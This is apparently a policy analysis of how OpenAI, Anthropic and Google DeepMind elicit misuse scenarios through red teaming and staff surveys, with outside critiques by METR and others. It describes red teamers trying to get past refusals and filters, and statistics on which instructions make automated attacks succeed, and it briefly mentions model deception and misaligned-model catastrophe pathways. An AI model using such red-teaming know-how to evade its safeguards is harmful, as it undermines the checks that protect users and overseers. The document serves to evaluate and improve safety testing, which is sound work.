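Developers have reasonable arguments for short lists. Anthropic says it can develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks, and that these safeguards often work for other threats too. For example, if models become able to help create new biological and chemical weapons, it plans to extend the protections it built for known ones to a wider set of uses. OpenAI argues that a high threshold ensures the most severe risks get proportionate attention.

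The argument for focusing on a few threats is strongest when each one needs several people to analyze it usefully. Suppose a developer has 12 specialists and needs at least three of them to study a threat properly. It can study four threats well, but if it tries to cover twelve, it will study them all badly. A filter for biological weapons also needs people to maintain it, fix weaknesses and vet users with exemptions, so adding another threat without adding staff could make existing safeguards worse.

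But finding scenarios takes much less work than fully analyzing them or building safeguards. Reviewers can screen a new scenario in minutes, so a developer could search widely and still build safeguards for only a few threats.

Success against a short list of threats is also weak evidence that a developer can handle others. Mowshowitz makes this point about the eight ways in which Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. He argues that handling those eight would be stronger evidence about unknown dangers if Anthropic hadn't designed its defences with them in mind. The same applies to misuse. A developer could test its existing safeguards by asking outsiders for threats that its staff had never seen and checking how many the safeguards would stop.

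### Who estimates, and who checks the estimates

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of scenarios | Internal research, past misuse, some outside advice | Internal research, recorded misuse, comparison with history | Foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Who makes the estimates | Staff, with outside experts if the company chooses | Internal specialists, usually with outside feedback | Staff, with some outside testing |
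| Published form | Tiers of capability | Ratings such as "low" | Levels of capability |
| Published scoring of past estimates | None | None, though it reviews past decisions | None |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models in the Preparedness Framework. In the governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input. Neither this document nor Anthropic's policy requires formal expert elicitation.

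Anthropic has more detailed rules for outside review. It requires a review if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that the trust didn't request one for the August report.

Outside reviewers can find missing scenarios. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation organisation METR objected that the argument in the February report's chapter on automated research overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can automate all of it. This is only one example, and it doesn't concern misuse. Reviewers who start from a finished report may also overlook omissions, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree. A developer could ask reviewers to list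 threats themselves before they read the company's list.

Anthropic's ratings are more informative about overall risk than capability tiers are, because the ratings account for safeguards. But Mowshowitz doesn't know of a strict definition that separates "very low" from "low", so the change in the misalignment rating could mean Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Nobody can calculate a calibration score from such ratings unless the company also records the probability range each one covers.

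Some of the missing numbers probably exist but are unpublished, since OpenAI says that it estimates probabilities for three categories and Anthropic says that it sometimes estimates expected damages. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, because a detailed account of the most likely attacks could help attackers. That reason applies much less to the number of experts, the spread of their estimates or the method of combining them.

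It is less likely that developers regularly score their past estimates. Anthropic's policy requires each new risk report to review changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and missed goals, among other things, but it doesn't require comparing earlier risk estimates with later events. Staff may still do this informally, though for catastrophes there is almost nothing to compare. Developers could score their predictions about more common events, such as test results or the number of accounts they will ban for fraud. They could give an outside reviewer a dated copy of these predictions, and the reviewer could publish the scores a year later without revealing the scenarios.

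## How well does expert red teaming elicit new scenarios?

Developers already invite outside experts to attack their models, and these experts could suggest scenarios that a short list of threats leaves out. But most published exercises test threats chosen in advance. There is good evidence that red teamers find faults in models, and much less evidence that they come up with new kinds of misuse.

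### Three jobs with one name

The US military used "red team" in the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. AI developers now use "red teaming" for at least three activities: inventing threats, testing whether a model helps with a given threat, and testing safeguards. People who test safeguards try to get past a model's refusals and filters, and some developers pay bounties for reports of successful attempts.

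*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise that shows how thoroughly experts can test threats they are given. The organisers set four scenarios in advance, one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and specified the attacker, goal and budget. Participants wrote down their plans on the first day. On the second day, one group returned to its plans with four hours' access to a model presented under a false name. The exercise produced 6,829 conversations with the model, about 1,700 per scenario, but participants had no reason to propose a fifth scenario.

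*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the discovery of novel risks as one of four goals for red teaming. It gives the example of testers who found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. This discovery was useful, but turning a fault in the model into a misuse scenario still requires somebody to work out who would exploit it and what harm would follow.

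A developer can have a network of experts without having a procedure for using it to find new threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. The developer had described a "strong network" of specialists but hadn't explicitly committed to using it to look for new types of risk.

### From recruitment to report

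OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test after considering early test results, past problems and how people are likely to use the model. They then recruit individual specialists, academic groups or red-teaming companies. These outside experts can narrow or broaden the areas, but they start from the company's priorities.

The developer also decides which version of the model the experts get. For open-ended discovery, Ahmad and colleagues recommend an early version without safeguards. But this version may be less capable than the finished model, so experts could overlook misuse that only becomes possible later. A version with all its safeguards shows what ordinary users could do, but its refusals may stop an expert from exploring an idea.

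For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets red teamers test whatever they like. For more structured work, it specifies the subjects and threat models. Red teamers usually submit their conversations with the model, along with a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and their reasons for that level. A "high" rating could mean that the harm is likely, that it would be severe, or both.

Anthropic uses more detailed scales. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide), and feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

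These experts did produce scenarios, so the exercise combined inventing threats with testing the model. But Anthropic published only the ratings, not the scenarios, and didn't report how many scenarios were new to its staff. The feasibility scale also doesn't account for whether anyone would attempt the attack, which strongly affects the result in Righetti's model of epidemics.

Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise on a defensive task, which is safer to study. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but a generalist's team got the highest score for innovation. This is weak evidence for inviting generalists, because three of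 the five teams had one, so a generalist's team would come first 60% of the time by luck.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported two further 16-hour exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. According to the findings quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what score would have made Anthropic conclude that the model had crossed its threshold.

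The exercises also suggest that experts should write down their own ideas before they use the model. Participants in the September tests found that it rarely produced novel ideas and kept converging on the same design, however they prompted it. Anthropic added in November that the newer model overestimates how novel minor variations are. Ten experts who develop scenarios with the same model may therefore produce ten versions of one idea, and the model may rate each version as new.

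### Who is missing

Expert panels are often small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 critique, estimates that Anthropic's chemical and biological exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but wanted more experts and an independent assessment.

A small panel can easily miss a threat that only a few specialists know about. Suppose one in ten specialists knows of a path to harm that the developer has overlooked. The chance that a panel of n includes at least one of them is

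1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 27% for three people, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Even then, the person who knows has to mention it.

Several developers may also rely on the same people. Amazon (2025) chose outside firms to test its Nova models partly because they had done red teaming for other developers. Their experience is valuable, but sharing testers reduces variety across the industry. In the example above, if two developers hire separate panels of three, the chance that at least one expert knows of the path is 47%, but it stays at 27% if they hire the same three people. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating red teaming may not widen its coverage either if the organiser assembles the team in the same way.

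Red teams often lack people from outside computing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who red-team language models, none of whom reported working on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. One thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some problems. Large developers do better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit scientists.

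Even when a developer includes people from other professions, it may not ask them about misuse. OpenAI's suggested areas of testing include medicine and law, but the questions for both are about the model's limitations, such as overconfidence and invented citations. A nurse who answered them would have no reason to describe how a criminal could use the model against a hospital. Adding one question about misuse would take almost no effort.

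An organiser can also plan for variety from the start. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on systems for detecting disease outbreaks. The organisers tried to include at least one person from each category of expertise, such as policy or security, in every group of four or five, and chose speculative scenarios to encourage breadth. They could probably get more ideas by having people write their ideas down alone before discussing them, since groups that start by talking tend to produce fewer.

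### What studies of red teaming have found

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming. In the crowd exercises, participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce, and more difficult types may have gone untested. Expert teams had more time, prioritised different risks and explored them in more detail. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time, a combination that Feffer and colleagues thought could produce more variety.

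Their survey also helps explain why red teamers disagree. In 69 of the 104 papers, researchers studied only harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Two people who rate the same insult differently may have different values, whereas disagreements about weapons are more likely to be about facts. In Anthropic's September exercise, two chemists rated the model 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0. Neither the median of 3 nor the mean of 2 explains the difference. The third chemist may have asked harder questions, been worse at using the model, or noticed errors that the others missed. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, so the chemist who gave the lowest score could be the best informed.

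The organiser's instructions also influence the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways instructions differ. They then adapted instructions from five real exercises to three types of harm, each described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tested the attacks on five models.

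| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Intermediate description | 16.1% |
| Very specific description | 17.3% |

The type of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). If an exercise finds few harms of some type, the instructions may be part of the reason.

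The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than those for the level of detail. The researchers varied the detail deliberately, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. No people took part in the simulations, so human red teamers may respond differently.

The higher success rate with examples is consistent with the experiments in which examples made people's drawings more alike. An attacker that copies one good example 100 times can succeed often and still find only one kind of harm. A developer that judges its red team by how many attacks succeed may therefore choose instructions that narrow the search. To measure discovery, the developer should count the distinct scenario classes the team found and how many of them were missing from the developer's own list.

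Red teamers also need to know what is already on the list. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for "novel" vulnerabilities in two models that anyone could download. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) points out that the company named types of vulnerability it was interested in, including deception and inappropriate tool use, but that it was unclear which vulnerabilities it already knew about. Entrants could only guess what would count as novel. An organiser could avoid this by showing entrants the list after they submit their first ideas.

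### What a staff survey shows about wording

Developers also ask their own staff for judgments. METR's May 2026 review of one staff survey is among the few detailed outside checks of a developer's internal elicitation. The survey was about AI research, not misuse, but similar questions could distort answers on either subject.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It used their answers as its main evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. For a catastrophe, that difference could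 determine whether a model is safe to release.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and the introduction told staff that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no". Contacting only people with high answers can bias a survey even when nobody applies pressure. If two people misread the question and answer too high, and two others answer too low, the follow-up corrects only the high answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic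 had pressed anyone strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Sixteen people are also too few to show what a company's staff believe. If they were a random sample, five of the 16 giving a higher answer would be consistent with anywhere from about 14% to 56% of all staff doing so. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of the model.

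### Red teaming against seven standards

The evidence on crowds, biases, Delphi and performance weighting suggests seven standards for eliciting and judging scenarios. The table compares these standards with OpenAI's 2024 account of its external red teaming and Anthropic's expert exercises from September 2026. "Not documented" means that the company didn't describe the practice in that source, though it may follow it.

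| Standard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first ideas | Partial | Partial |
| No leading examples | Partial | Not documented |
| Varied panel | Documented | Partial |
| Numerical estimates with ranges | Not documented | Partial |
| Seed questions | Not documented | Not documented |
| Preserved dissent | Partial | Documented |
| Later scoring | Not documented | Not documented |

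Both companies get "partial" for independent first ideas. OpenAI's red teamers each record their own findings but start from areas its staff chose. Anthropic's experts gave individual ratings but developed their scenarios with the model. OpenAI gets "partial" for leading examples because only its exploratory exercises have open-ended instructions.

OpenAI considers profession, education, gender, age, location and language when it assembles a red team. Anthropic's panel included specialists in several fields but was small. Anthropic also had science fellows on its staff try the task. Anthropic's numerical ratings are not probabilities and have no ranges, but it preserved dissent well by plotting every expert's rating and reporting the chemist's score of 0. OpenAI asks red teamers for their individual reasons but doesn't explain what happens when they disagree.

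OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can run on later models. These tests check whether a problem has returned but don't show whether its original "high" rating was right.

### Was red teaming ever meant to estimate probability?

A developer could object that the table holds red teaming to the wrong standards, since its purpose is to find problems, not to estimate how likely they are. None of the four goals that Ahmad and colleagues list is to estimate probabilities. The objection is fair for an exercise that only tests safeguards, because a developer doesn't need calibrated forecasts to know that it should fix a failed filter.

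The defence applies only to numerical estimates, seed questions and later scoring, which are mainly about probability. The other practices in the table (collecting first ideas independently, avoiding leading examples, using a varied panel and preserving dissent) all help people find new threats, which is one of OpenAI's stated goals.

It also fails when a developer uses the results to judge risk. Expert ratings were an important part of Anthropic's case that its September model couldn't replace rare weapons specialists. That conclusion feeds into an overall risk rating such as "low", which is partly a judgment of probability. If red teamers don't estimate that probability, someone else has to, and the developer should explain who and how.

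### How secrecy limits panels

Developers have good reasons to keep some panels small. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can produce dangerous information, such as a little-known way around safeguards. They also expect that, as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. Few people are qualified to answer the most specialised weapons questions, and some of them work for governments that restrict what they can discuss.

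Adding people to a panel increases both the chance of finding a threat and the chance of a leak. Suppose each panellist has a 10% chance of knowing about an overlooked path and a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous. A panel of ten then has a 65% chance of including someone who knows about the path and about a 10% chance of a leak. With fifty panellists, those chances rise to over 99% and about 39%. Whether the larger panel is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do.

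A developer can avoid much of this conflict by separating the people who suggest scenarios from those who test them. A bank clerk can suggest a type of fraud without seeing a model's answers or anyone else's ideas. The developer can collect suggestions from hundreds of people this way and have a few vetted specialists test the dangerous ones. The collected list would still need protection, and in biology even a short description can reveal too much. But most of the people missing from current panels know about hospitals, banks or crime, where describing a type of misuse is rarely dangerous.

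Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only biological tests for which developers had published enough to interpret the results. Anthropic released its August 2026 risk report with redactions. METR saw unpublished material for its review of the staff survey, but had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and give Anthropic a veto over publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

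Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold details about the panels themselves, and Anthropic already publishes its rating scales and each expert's ratings. A developer could also report how many scenario classes its red team proposed and how many were new to its staff. These counts would directly measure how well red teaming finds new scenarios.
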